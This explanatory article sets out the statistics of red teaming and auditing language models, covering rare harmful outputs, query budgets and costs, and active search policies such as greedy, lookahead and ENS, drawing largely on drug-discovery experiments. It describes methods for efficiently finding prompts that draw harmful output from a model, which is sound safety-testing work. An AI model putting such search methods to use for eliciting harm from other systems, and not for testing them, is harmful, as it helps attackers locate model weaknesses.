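# Adaptive query allocation for finding harmful model behaviour

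## Rare harmful outputs and limited query budgets

Red teaming is the practice of querying an AI model to find inputs that make it behave harmfully. Auditing is broader and includes examining a model, or the records of its use, for harmful behaviour whether or not anyone attacks it. Both are difficult because developers train large language models (programs that write text in reply to a text prompt) to refuse harmful requests, which has made harmful outputs rare, and testers can examine only a limited number of outputs. Adaptive query allocation uses the results so far to choose the next test, instead of fixing the whole list of tests in advance or drawing it at random.

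Rare failures matter because deployed models handle so many queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, calculate that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, would produce one harmful output a day on average. A test of 1,000 such queries would produce no harmful outputs 99.9% of the time.

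A tester might have 5,000 prompts, four sampling settings and a budget of 2,000 queries. Each setting specifies choices that affect which output the model draws for a prompt, such as the temperature (how far the draw strays from the most likely words), top-p (a cut-off that excludes the least likely words), the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text) and the random seed. One query consists of running one prompt once under one setting and having a judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, label the output harmful or not. Trying every prompt once under every setting would take 20,000 queries, ten times the budget.

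### What a query costs

Every query takes model time and a judgement, and some also need a person's attention. For short texts, an automated judgement costs almost nothing. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, labels cost about 8 cents each from human annotators and about a tenth of a cent each from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A page of chemistry, however, takes much longer to judge than a TikTok comment.

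Expert review costs far more. *Metric Match* (2026) puts labelling by expert oncologists at up to $500 an hour. At five minutes per output, which is a guess and too low for many outputs, reviewing 2,000 outputs would cost about $83,000. Volume is a problem even at ordinary wages. For *When Scanners Lie* (2026), Erez, Hofman and colleagues collected about 23,000 prompt–output pairs by running one automated testing tool on three models. One person spending five minutes on each pair would need about a working year to read them all, which is why such tools rely on automated judges.

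Running the model itself becomes expensive when it is an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks over many steps. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or $1.84 a run. So depending on the project, the budget of 2,000 may reflect the cost of computing or the number of outputs an expert can read before a release date.

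### Prevalence and failure probability

A target is a member of the rare class the tester is looking for, here a prompt that yields harmful output. Prevalence is the share of items in the pool that are targets. A prompt's failure probability is the chance that one output drawn for it, under given settings, is harmful. Other names for failure probability include "elicitation probability" (Jones and colleagues) and "latent failure probability" (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*).

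Two invented pools show why the difference matters. Suppose the sampling setting has no effect. In pool A, 50 of the 5,000 prompts fail one time in ten and the rest never fail, so prevalence is 1%. In pool B, every prompt fails one time in a thousand, so prevalence is 100%. The average failure probability is 1 in 1,000 in both pools, so a tester who sends random queries and counts harmful outputs could not tell them apart. But only pool A has a bad region to find, which is the 50 prompts that sometimes fail.

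Real pools lie somewhere in between. Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench through the model Qwen 2.5 7B. With five outputs per prompt, 7.50% of outputs were unsafe and 771 prompts failed at least once, a measured prevalence of 13.5%. With 150 outputs per prompt, the unsafe share was almost unchanged at 7.54%, but 1,554 prompts failed at least once, which raised measured prevalence to 27.3%.

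Prevalence therefore depends on how a tester defines a failing prompt. If any non-zero failure probability is enough, failing prompts may no longer be rare. Angell and colleagues found that 74% of 313 harmful requests drew at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B within 10,000 tries, compared with 1.6% when they took a single answer built from the most likely next words. A tester can instead count only prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen level. Jones and colleagues call the share of queries above that level the behaviour frequency.

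Settings can also change one of the two quantities without much change in the other. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings, drawing 49 outputs per request under each setting. The share of single outputs that the judge labelled harmful stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one harmful output among the 49 rose with temperature. Raising the temperature lowered the probability of a harmful output for many requests, but it raised the probability for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which made at least one harmful output in 49 draws noticeably more likely.

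### What random sampling finds

Random sampling is the standard against which any cleverer method has to justify itself, and its arithmetic is short. The expected number of hits equals the budget times the hit rate:

expected hits = budget × hit rate

Under random choice, the expected hit rate is the average failure probability over the pool. In both invented pools, a budget of 2,000 queries therefore yields 2,000 × 0.001 = 2 harmful outputs on average, with about a 13.5% chance of finding none.

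Now suppose someone told the tester which 50 prompts in pool A were the bad ones. Spreading the 2,000 queries over them, 40 to each, would yield 200 expected hits. Lift is the hit rate among chosen items divided by the hit rate under random choice, and here it is 100. No such tip could help in pool B, where every query has the same chance and the lift is 1 whatever the tester does. An adaptive method has to earn its lift by working out from results where the bad prompts are, and it can only do so if the pool is uneven to begin with. (The 200 hits would also come from only 50 prompts. A distinct failure, meaning a failing prompt or kind of failure counted once however often it recurs, is a different unit from a hit.)

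For a single prompt with failure probability p, each output is harmless with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, N outputs are all harmless with probability

(1 − p)^N

If a prompt produces a harmful output with probability p = 1 in 1,000, a tester who runs it N = 100 times has about a 90.5% chance of seeing none (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). The table gives this chance for other values of p and N.

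| Failure probability | 10 outputs | 100 outputs | 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90.4% | 36.6% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

The same formula, with the pool's average rate in place of p, gives the chance that a whole test finds no harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses it to calculate how many prompts a test needs. If the true harm rate is 1%, a tester needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of finding no harmful output below 5%. The number grows in inverse proportion to the rate, so a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 prompts, more than the 2,000 in the running example, and 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000. Kaur's bounds assume roughly independent trials within a fixed budget, and the paper regards the behaviour of adaptive methods at very low harm rates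 as the most important open question bearing on those bounds.

### Four goals that call for different queries

"Finding harmful behaviour" can mean at least four things, and a method of allocating 2,000 queries that works well for one may work poorly for another.

A tester may want to find as many failures as possible, for instance to use in retraining the model. Active search methods do this by choosing tests one after another to maximize the number of targets (here, failures) found within a budget, with every target counting equally.

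If only the single worst failure matters, Bayesian optimisation is the best fit. It uses a surrogate model, a quick-to-run statistical model fitted to the results so far, to pick tests with a good chance of beating the worst case yet found. "Worst" may mean the most harmful output or the prompt that fails most reliably. Jones and colleagues use the latter sense when they define worst-query risk as the highest failure probability among the queries sampled. In practice, optimisation and search can overlap. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses Bayesian optimisation to collect many diverse failing test cases under a query limit, which is closer to search.

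Fifty failures may all expose the same weakness in different words. A search guided by one harmfulness score can select the same effective family of attacks over and over, as *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Diversity search tries to find different kinds of failure, typically by keeping an archive of strong results that differ from one another. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026) applies this method to prompts that draw toxic replies, judging strength by the toxicity of the reply and difference by the theme of the prompt. Active search can also encourage diversity, as *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) does by giving less value to each further find of a familiar kind.

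Unlike the other goals, estimating how often harm occurs requires a number rather than a collection of examples. Active testing serves this goal. As *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) describes it, the tester labels a small, informative subset and uses an estimator to recover performance on the full pool. Choosing which items to label can itself take a lot of computation, and *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) is largely about reducing it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that finding an input that triggers a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs. A search in which 5% of queries trigger harm has not measured a 5% harm rate, because the queries were chosen from areas where harm was likely.

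*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) shows that finding targets and estimating what share of points are targets can require very different queries. The researchers scattered 250 points over a square and labelled all those near the centre or a corner as targets. Starting from one known target, a search method and an estimation method, called active surveying, each chose ten more points from this set. The researchers repeated this 100 times. The search method concentrated on places where it had learned that targets lay, including the centre. Active surveying avoided the corners, because points there revealed little about the square as a whole.

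### Where active search came from

The 2012 paper built on a 2011 workshop paper and gave a full decision-theoretic treatment of active search. Its setting is a finite set of items, an unknown subset of targets and an expensive test that shows whether any given item is a target. The value of a search is the number of targets it has found when the budget runs out. A policy is a rule that uses the results so far to choose the next query. The best policy takes far too long to compute on problems of realistic size, so in practice people use approximations.

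Garnett and colleagues tried their approximations on 38,079 computer science papers linked by citations, of which 2,198 had appeared at NIPS, a machine learning conference. The task was to start from one NIPS paper and find others with 500 queries. Random choice would find 29 on average. Their best version found 187, about 6.4 times as many.

Drug discovery soon became the main testing area. Garnett, Gärtner and colleagues (2015), in *Introducing the 'active search' method for iterative virtual screening*, tested the approach on 120 classes of compounds. In *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018) mixed between 200 and 1,488 active compounds into 100,000 others for each of 120 biological activities, so that targets made up less than 1.5% of the pool. They allowed 500 queries. Random choice would find fewer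 than eight actives on average, while the adaptive policies averaged between 255 and 303, depending on the policy and how the molecules were encoded. The researchers used stored data rather than new laboratory tests, and only presumed that the 100,000 other compounds were inactive, but a few wrong labels are unlikely to explain a more than thirtyfold improvement. Later work, such as *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024), applied the method to pools of several million compounds.

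The tester's problem resembles the chemists', with prompts in place of compounds and a judge in place of the laboratory assay, but the chemists' results depend on conditions that a pool of prompts may not meet. One test is enough to establish whether a compound is active, whereas a prompt can fail on the fortieth draw after 39 harmless ones. Similar molecules tend to share their activity, so one hit helps locate the next, but only experiments can show whether similar prompts also tend to fail together. The chemists' score also gives every active compound equal credit, which is a poor measure for a tester if half the failing prompts are paraphrases of one request. How much of the advantage over random sampling carries over to prompts depends on how far each of these conditions holds.

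## Search policies that plan for the remaining budget

When a single test settles whether an item is a target, as the chemists assume, there is an exact rule for finding the most targets on average. Researchers instead use approximations that either look only a few queries ahead or look to the end of the budget in a simplified way. In theory, looking further ahead can multiply the number of targets found by an arbitrarily large factor. In simulated searches for drugs and materials, it found a few percent more targets than a policy with no foresight.

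### Working backwards from the last query

The exact rule requires a finite pool, a fixed number of queries and a surrogate model that estimates the probability that each untested item is a target and updates these estimates after every result. In most of the experiments below, the surrogate is a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts an item's label from the labels of the most similar items already tested. Researchers still judge a search by the number of targets it finds. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (2026) uses this measure but notes that a measured property value carries more information than the yes-or-no label derived from it.

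The derivation uses backward induction, which starts with the last query and works backwards. With one query left, the result can't inform a later choice, so the tester should pick the item with the highest probability.

With two queries left, the tester has to consider how the next result will change the last choice. For each candidate, the surrogate revises the other items' probabilities twice, once assuming the candidate is a target and once assuming it is not, and the tester notes the highest probability in each case. The average of these two values, weighted by how likely each result is, gives the probability that the last query finds a target. Adding the candidate's own probability of being a target gives the value of testing it now.

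The same reasoning extends to three queries, then four, and so on. Write D for the results so far and p(x | D) for the probability that item x is a target. Let V(x, k | D) be the expected number of targets from the next k queries if the tester starts with x and chooses as well as possible afterwards. Then

V(x, k | D) = p(x | D) + E[ max V(x′, k − 1 | D′) ]

Here D′ is D with the label of x added, the maximum runs over the untested items x′, and E averages over the two possible labels of x. The first term is the immediate hit, and the second is the expected number of later hits, which is zero when k = 1. Jiang's thesis, *Efficient Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design*, derives the formula step by step and describes the first term as exploitation (using what the tester already knows) and the second as exploration (learning something for later).

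With k queries left, the next query can find at most one target, and the queries after it can find up to k − 1 more. An item that is probably not a target may therefore still be the best one to test when 2,000 queries remain, if its label would reveal a lot about hundreds of others. The maximum number of later hits that this information can add falls as the budget shrinks, so the best policy shifts from learning to collecting targets without a preset number of queries for each.

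Planning for the whole remaining budget can take too much computation. Each remaining query multiplies the number of possibilities by up to 2n, because there are up to n items to choose from and two possible labels. With l queries left, the calculation therefore takes on the order of (2n)^l steps. For a pool of 5,000 prompts, planning three queries ahead takes about 10^12 steps, and planning all 2,000 would take about 10^8000.

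### Looking one or two queries ahead

The usual workaround is to plan only a few queries ahead. An l-step lookahead policy chooses each query as if only l queries remained, observes the result, and then repeats the calculation with the same l. One-step lookahead is the greedy policy, which always queries the item currently most likely to be a target. Two-step lookahead also considers how the result of a query would help choose the next one.

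Looking even a few queries ahead takes a lot of computing. Garnett and colleagues timed single choices on their pool of about 38,000 computer science papers. One-step lookahead took about 0.002 seconds. Done naively, two-step lookahead took 166 seconds, while three-step would have taken about 146 days and four-step about 30,500 years. They then found a way to discard most items early. If a miss never raises another item's probability, and a hit raises it by at most a known amount, then an item's current probability limits how valuable testing it could be. The search can discard any item whose limit is below the value of testing the most likely item. This cut the times to 0.2 seconds for two-step lookahead, 15 seconds for three-step and 745 seconds for four-step. At 745 seconds a choice, a search with 500 queries would still need more than four days of computing.

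A small invented pool shows what a search policy can gain by looking ahead. The pool contains many isolated items, each of which is a target with probability 0.3, independently of the others. It also contains one cluster of items that share a label, so all of them are targets with probability 0.2 and otherwise none are. The table compares starting with the cluster to testing only isolated items.

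| Queries left | Start with the cluster | Isolated items only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.90 |

With one query left, the isolated item is the better choice, with 0.3 expected hits against 0.2 for a cluster item. With two left, starting with a cluster item gives a 0.2 chance of two hits, because one hit guarantees the next. If it misses, the tester can still query an isolated item. The expected number of hits is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64, against 0.60 for two isolated items. With three left, the same calculation gives 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.08, against 0.90 for three isolated items.

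The greedy policy never tries the cluster while isolated items remain, so its expected total over three queries is 0.90. Trying one isolated item and then switching to the cluster gives an expected total of 0.3 + 0.64 = 0.94. That is better than greedy but worse than starting with the cluster, because a hit in the cluster is worth more when more queries remain to follow it up.

Garnett and colleagues use an even smaller pool, with one isolated item and two items that share a label. With two queries, the tester should start with the linked pair, however unlikely the pair are to be targets. Suppose the isolated item is a target with probability 0.9 and the pair are targets with probability 0.1. Starting with the pair yields 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.01 expected hits, and starting with the isolated item yields 1.00. If the pair are not targets, both orders give the same expected total. If they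 are, starting with the pair guarantees two hits, while starting with the isolated item guarantees one hit and gives a 0.9 chance of a second.

### Treating the rest of the budget as one batch

Lookahead policies ignore everything beyond their horizon. *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2017) proposed a policy that accounts for the whole remaining budget but simplifies how the tester will use it. The policy, efficient nonmyopic search (ENS), scores each item as if the tester had to choose all the remaining queries at once after learning that item's label.

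That assumption removes the branching. The expected number of hits in a batch is the sum of its items' probabilities, even when their labels depend on one another, so the best batch consists of the items with the highest probabilities. With k queries left, the score is

score(x) = p(x | D) + E[ sum of the k − 1 largest p(x′ | D′) ]

To score an item x with k queries left, the tester supposes that x is a target, updates the surrogate and adds up the k − 1 largest probabilities among the other unqueried items. The tester then does the same supposing that x is not a target, averages the two sums weighted by the probability of each label, and adds x's own probability. The policy queries the item with the highest score, observes its real label and starts again with one query fewer.

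In the invented pool with three queries left, a cluster item scores 0.2 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.08 and an isolated item scores 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.90. The isolated item's true value is slightly higher, at 0.94, because ENS leaves out the option of trying the cluster later and then changing course. In general, if the surrogate is right, the score never exceeds an item's true value, because a plan fixed in advance cannot beat one that the tester may revise. The shortfall can be large. With ten queries left and at least ten items in the cluster, the cluster item's score and true value are both 4.16, while the isolated item scores 3.00 and has a true value of 4.02. ENS still chooses the right item, but it puts the cluster item's advantage at 1.16 when the true advantage is 0.14.

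ENS exactly matches the best policy on the last two queries, because with two left the "batch" is a single item. It would also be exact if the remaining labels became independent of one another once the next label was known. Jiang and colleagues argue that this may be roughly true after the search has tested many well-spaced items.

The computation is manageable. A simple implementation takes on the order of n² log n steps per query. With a nearest-neighbour surrogate, one new label changes the probabilities of only a few other items, so the amount of computation is close to that of two-step lookahead. Discarding items that cannot be the best choice reduces it further. On pools of about 100,000 compounds, this step removed about 93% of candidates at each query and cut the time for a complete search from roughly a day to roughly an hour.

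To see how ENS behaves, Jiang and colleagues repeated the 2012 demonstration on 500 points, with targets near the centre and corners of a square. ENS and two-step lookahead each started from a target at the centre and had 200 queries. Two-step lookahead used its first 100 queries to collect the central targets, then rarely found those in the corners. ENS used its first 100 around the edge of the central group and in some of the corners, and left many near-certain targets until the end. ENS found about 40 more targets on average.

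### What no fast policy can guarantee

Such approximations have proven worst-case limits. Garnett and colleagues proved that, for any lookahead length, there are problems on which a slightly longer lookahead finds more targets by an arbitrarily large factor.

Suppose a pool holds 500 single items, each with a 1% chance of being a target, and 500 clusters of 500 items each. Each cluster has a 0.9% chance of being all targets and otherwise contains none. With 500 queries, the greedy policy tests the single items, because 1% is more than 0.9%, and finds 5 targets on average. Two-step lookahead chooses the clusters, because a hit in one guarantees a second hit. It tests one item per cluster until it finds a target, which takes a little over a hundred queries on average, then spends the rest of the budget on that cluster. It finds about 390 targets on average.

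Longer horizons have the same weakness. A policy that looks l queries ahead treats a cluster of l items the same as a much larger one, so it will choose the small cluster if the small cluster is slightly more likely to be good. Lower probabilities and larger budgets can make the loss arbitrarily large.

Jiang and colleagues proved the broader result that a policy cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best policy's expected hits, however small, if its computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the pool. The theorem covers policies that learn about the pool only by using the surrogate to compute an item's probability given some set of results smaller than the budget. The best policy has the same restriction but unlimited computing time.

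The proof constructs pools containing many clusters that look identical, only one of which consists of targets. A small secret set of items encodes which cluster it is, and these items are scattered among far more isolated items that look just like them. The code adds labels modulo 2, so only whether the total is odd or even matters. Knowing all but one of the labels in such a sum reveals no more about the result than knowing none. The surrogate's probabilities for the clusters therefore stay the same until a policy happens to query enough of the secret items together, and the number of combinations to try grows faster than any polynomial.

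With unlimited computing, the best policy can find the secret set by trying every combination on the surrogate before making any queries. It then uses half its budget to test the secret items, which reveal where the treasure is, and the other half to collect it, so it can expect hits on more than half its queries. A fast policy almost certainly misses the secret set and finds only stray targets. As the pool grows, its share of the best policy's total shrinks towards zero at least as fast as 1/√(log n), which is a slow rate.

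Both policies have the same number of queries, so the difference between them comes entirely from computation. Producing that difference also requires a deliberately coded pool. Similar molecules tend to behave alike, and that pattern is much easier to learn than a sum modulo 2. Jiang leaves open which conditions on a pool would allow a fast policy with a guarantee, and concludes that until someone finds them, there is little point in asking more of an algorithm than good experimental results.

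### What planning added for drugs and metallic glasses

The largest experiment is the drug screening already described, with 120 activity classes and 500 queries per search. Jiang and colleagues ran 20 searches per class for each of two "fingerprints", ECFP4 and GpiDAPH3, starting each search from one known active compound. A fingerprint encodes a molecule's chemical features as a string of ones and zeros, and so determines which molecules count as similar.

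For comparison, they also labelled a sample of about 5,000 compounds, trained the same nearest-neighbour model on it, and then chose the 500 unlabelled compounds with the highest predicted probabilities in a single batch. This is the one-shot classifier in the table.

The same policies searched 118,678 known alloys for bulk metallic glasses, which are tougher and more resistant to wear than crystalline alloys. About 4% of the alloys were targets. The last row comes from repeating the citation search on a slightly larger pool of 39,788 papers, 5.5% of which had appeared at NIPS.

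| Search | Queries | Random (expected) | One-shot classifier | Greedy | Two-step | ENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, ECFP4 | 500 | 1 to 7 | 189 | 289 | 297 | 303 |
| Drugs, GpiDAPH3 | 500 | 1 to 7 | 134 | 255 | 261 | 276 |
| Metallic glasses | 900 | 36 | – | 798 | 802 | 815 |
| NIPS papers | 500 | 28 | – | 141 | 155 | 189 |

In the drug and metallic glass searches, most of ENS's improvement over random choice came from adapting to earlier results, since the greedy policy achieved between 92% and 98% of that improvement. Planning ahead added about 5% and 8% to greedy's total for the two drug fingerprints and 2% for the glasses. Across all the drug searches, ENS also beat two-step lookahead by a small but statistically significant margin, finding 5.3 more compounds with ECFP4 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 8.6) and 14.8 more with GpiDAPH3 (11.2 to 18.4).

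The one-shot classifier did much worse than greedy despite having ten times as many labels, probably because most of those labels were uninformative. A representative 5% sample contains only about 10 to 74 of a class's active compounds, whereas the greedy policy tests compounds near its earlier hits and has found hundreds of actives by the end of a typical search. Jiang and colleagues also tried a crude policy that chose half of its 500 queries at random and the other half greedily. It found 189 actives with ECFP4 and 170 with GpiDAPH3, matching or beating the classifier with a fraction of the labels.

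Planning added so little partly because there was little room to improve on the greedy policy. On the metallic glasses, 798 of 900 greedy queries were hits, so even a perfect policy could have found only 13% more. Some drug classes had just 200 actives, fewer than the number of queries.

In the citation search, ENS found 34% more targets than greedy, which found a target on only 28% of its queries. The figures vary between versions of this search. In the original, Garnett and colleagues reported that greedy found 167 papers and two-step lookahead found 180. But in the later experiment, ENS found about 35 more papers than two-step, a difference too large to be due to chance.

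Planning can matter even more when the targets form separate groups. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* reports a test on 70,000 small pictures of clothing, in which three of the ten garment types were the targets. The researchers removed enough of these to leave them at about 6% of the pool. With 100 queries, greedy found 52 targets on average and ENS found 88. Greedy tends to stay in the first group of targets it finds. The same paper includes a search for places in Côte d'Ivoire with high rates of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis. The greedy policy's queries stayed around the central region where it started, while a policy trained to imitate ENS found a larger cluster to the south.

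So the 2 to 8 percent range applies to the drug and metallic-glass searches and is not a general rule. Planning adds little when one hit in the pool leads to many others, but it can help more when the targets form several groups that are far apart and the first group found is small.

### Paying early for hits that come later

A policy that explores usually falls behind at first. In the citation search, ENS trailed the greedy policy and two-step lookahead for about the first 80 queries. On the drug data, ENS spent the first 100 to 200 of the 500 queries mainly exploring, with little immediate reward, but finished ahead of two-step lookahead.

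The metallic-glass experiment shows the effect of the budget, because Jiang and colleagues ran ENS separately for budgets of 100, 300, 500, 700 and 900 queries. After 100 queries, ENS with a budget of 100 had found 94.5 targets on average, the greedy policy had found 90.8, and ENS with a budget of 900 had found 89.0. After 900 queries, ENS with a budget of 900 had found 815 targets and the greedy policy had found 798.

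A tester who plans for 900 queries but has to stop after 100 may therefore find less than the greedy policy would have. The loss was small here, but ENS still needs a realistic budget. If a release date might cut testing short, it is safer to plan for the number of queries that will certainly be possible than for the number the tester hopes to run.

Simpler ways of exploring, such as spending part of the budget on learning and then turning greedy, have not done as well. Jiang tested a version that first queried the items for which the surrogate's predictions were least certain, switching to greedy at nine different points between 10% and 90% of the budget. On the citation data, the best version came close to two-step lookahead but stayed far behind ENS. On the drug and metallic-glass data, it showed no advantage. Random exploration fared worse. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep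 imitation learning* reports ten drug searches with 100 queries each, in which pure greedy found 81 actives on average. Starting with 10, 20 or 30 random queries reduced that average to 75, 68 and 61 respectively, because random choice almost never finds an active when only 0.5% of compounds are active.

Another approach gives uncertain items a bonus. A common form of this, the upper-confidence-bound score, is

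p + β√(p(1 − p))

where p is the item's probability of being a target and β sets the size of the bonus. It works poorly in this setting for a reason that is easy to miss. Below p = 0.5, both terms rise with p. If no item in the pool is more likely than not to be a target, the score ranks the items exactly as the greedy policy does, however large β is. Once some items pass 0.5, a large β can steer the search away from near-certain hits. In Jiang's drug searches, performance improved steadily as the bonus shrank, until the policy became greedy.

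The bonus measures how uncertain the item's own label is, while ENS measures how much learning that label would raise the best probabilities elsewhere in the pool. An item's label can be very uncertain yet give no information about other items, as with the isolated items in the invented pool.

### A network that imitates ENS

ENS is slow on pools of several million items because it has to rescore every candidate before each query. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* reports roughly ten hours per query for 6.7 million compounds, so a search of 100 queries would take about six weeks. The paper's solution is to train a small neural network to imitate ENS's choices. "Amortized" means that most of the computation happens once, during training, and every later search benefits from it.

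The network receives four inputs for each untested item: its probability of being a target, the number of queries left, the summed probabilities of its nearest untested neighbours, and the summed similarity between it and those neighbours. The number of neighbours is one fewer than the number of queries left, so the sums cover a wide region around each item when many queries remain and narrow to its immediate surroundings as the budget runs down.

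The researchers trained the network on artificial search problems small enough for ENS to solve quickly, with targets in clumps that varied in number and size. In each of 50 rounds, they let the current network conduct three searches, recorded the situations it reached, computed the query ENS would have chosen in each, and retrained the network on all the choices collected so far. Letting the network conduct the searches matters because it makes mistakes that ENS would not and has to learn how to continue from them. On the clothing pictures, the finished network found 86 targets in 100 queries, compared with 60 for a network trained only on recordings of ENS's own searches and 75 for one trained by trial and error without ENS.

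The table gives the average number of targets found in 100 queries.

| Search | Greedy | ENS | Imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease hotspots | 48.2 | 57.7 | 57.3 |
| Clothing pictures | 51.7 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| Metallic glasses | 88.8 | 91.1 | 89.9 |
| Drugs, about 100,000 compounds | 80.7 | 86.8 | 85.3 |
| Drug-like molecules, over 1.5 million | 11.2 | – | 15.5 |
| Drugs, 6.7 million compounds | 36.9 | – | 39.8 |

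The network performed nearly as well as ENS on all four problems that ENS could handle. On a pool of 6.7 million compounds, it took about 37 minutes per query, or a little over two and a half days for 100 queries. It found an average of 39.8 active compounds there, compared with 36.9 for greedy search, but this difference is smaller than the standard error of either average. Both methods clearly beat random choice, which would find an average of 0.03 active compounds in 100 queries because only 0.03% of the pool was active, so here too nearly all of the benefit came from adaptation.

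The network also shares the limits of ENS, which it was trained to imitate, and it did not quite match ENS anywhere. When the researchers tried to improve it further by letting it learn from a series of 100 searches in the same pool, it got worse. A tester with a pool of 5,000 prompts would not need the network's extra speed, since plain ENS got through 500 queries on 100,000 compounds in about an hour. The network would be more useful to a developer searching millions of stored conversations.

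### When the surrogate is wrong

Every policy described here relies on the surrogate's probabilities. Greedy uses only the current ones, and mainly needs them to put the items in roughly the right order. Two-step lookahead and ENS plan ahead, so they also rely on the surrogate's predictions of how those probabilities will change after future results. Jiang and colleagues warn that planning ahead depends crucially on the model being correct, and might do harm when it is wrong. They list designing policies that withstand such errors as an open problem.

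In the invented pool, suppose the surrogate assigns the cluster items a shared label, when each is independently a target with probability 0.2. Its current probabilities are all correct, but the link between the items is false. With three queries left, a tester who plans ahead starts with the cluster, expecting 1.08 hits. If the first item is a target, the tester queries another cluster item, which the surrogate now rates as a certain target but which still has only a 0.2 chance of being one. If the tester returns to the isolated items after the first miss, the true expectation is about 0.78 hits. The greedy policy would query only the isolated items, for an expected 0.90 hits whether or not the link was real.

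That is a loss of about 14% against greedy, larger than the 2% to 8% that planning gained on the drug and metallic-glass data. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one comes from a toy pool with a badly wrong surrogate and the other from real data with a reasonable one. Still, the comparison suggests that a tester should have some evidence that hits predict other hits before using queries to explore. The tester could get this evidence by checking whether the surrogate's revised probabilities for items already tested matched the labels that followed.

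A tester can also plan fewer steps ahead. The same danger arises in Bayesian optimisation, where errors in the model can build up as the policy plans further ahead. *Why Non-myopic Bayesian Optimization is Promising and How Far Should We Look-ahead?* (Yue, 2019) estimates the damage a wrong model would do and uses the estimate to decide, at each stage of the search, how many steps to look ahead. In active search, the same reasoning would favour greedy choices until the surrogate's predictions have held up, and longer planning after that.

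## Choosing queries in batches

So far the tester has seen each result before choosing the next query, but laboratories and model testers rarely work that way. Screening machines process plates of 96 or more compounds at a time, and testers usually send model queries in parallel because sending them one by one would take far longer. In *QuickScope*, Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown (2026) call language-model evaluation "naturally batched and parallel".

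A batch is a set of queries that the tester chooses before seeing any of their results. A budget of T queries in batches of b gives T/b rounds, and the tester can adjust the choice of queries only between rounds. For example, 2,000 queries in batches of 100 give 20 rounds and 19 chances to adjust.

### What a batch gives up

The invented pool from the previous section, which has isolated items and one cluster of items that share a label, shows where the loss from batching comes from. With three queries, a tester who sends them one at a time starts with the cluster and expects 1.08 hits. A tester who must send all three at once does best by choosing three isolated items, and expects 0.90.

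With two rounds, the order of the batch sizes matters. If the first round has two queries and the second has one, the best plan starts with one cluster item and one isolated item, and yields 0.94. If the first round has one query and the second has two, the tester gets the full 1.08, because only the first result helps in choosing later queries, so the other two can be sent together. Similarly, *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that for repeated choices among options of unknown success rate, a policy that can adjust its batch sizes to the results is more powerful than one with sizes fixed in advance.

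The loss can be far larger than in this example. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic batch active search*, proved that there are problems on which

(best expected hits, one at a time) / (best expected hits, batches of b) ≥ c × b / log T

for some constant c. This ratio is called the adaptivity gap, and on these problems it grows in proportion to the batch size.

The proof uses a pool in which a binary tree of items, T/2 levels deep, encodes the location of one large cluster of targets. Each of the tree's 2^(T/2) exits leads to a cluster of T/2 items, and only one of these clusters consists of targets. To find it, the tester queries the item at the top of the tree, goes left on a miss (the item is not a target) or right on a hit (it is), and repeats this at every level. In a tree with three levels, the results miss, hit, miss lead left, right, left to the third of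 eight clusters.

A tester who sends queries one at a time needs T/2 of them to descend the tree and spends the other T/2 collecting targets. A tester who sends queries in batches has to choose items several levels down before seeing which branches the upper items lead to. Covering every route through six levels takes 63 queries and covering seven takes 127, so a batch of 100 guarantees only six levels of progress.

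The tester could instead try a few long routes, but this would almost certainly fail. Each tree item is a target with probability 100 log T / b, so the chance that any given run of b/10 items lies on the correct path is at most about 1/T^10. After all T/b rounds, the tester has almost certainly found fewer than T/10 of the T/2 steps. The cluster stays hidden, so the expected number of hits is at most about 100 T log T / b, essentially all from scattered targets in the tree. Dividing T/2 by this bound gives b / (200 log T).

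These constants are too large for the proof to apply to ordinary test budgets. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the tree requires b to be at least 100 log T, which is about 620 for a budget of 500 and 760 for a budget of 2,000. The theorem shows that there is no general guarantee that batching reduces performance only slightly, but only experiments can show how much a batch of 50 reduces it on real data.

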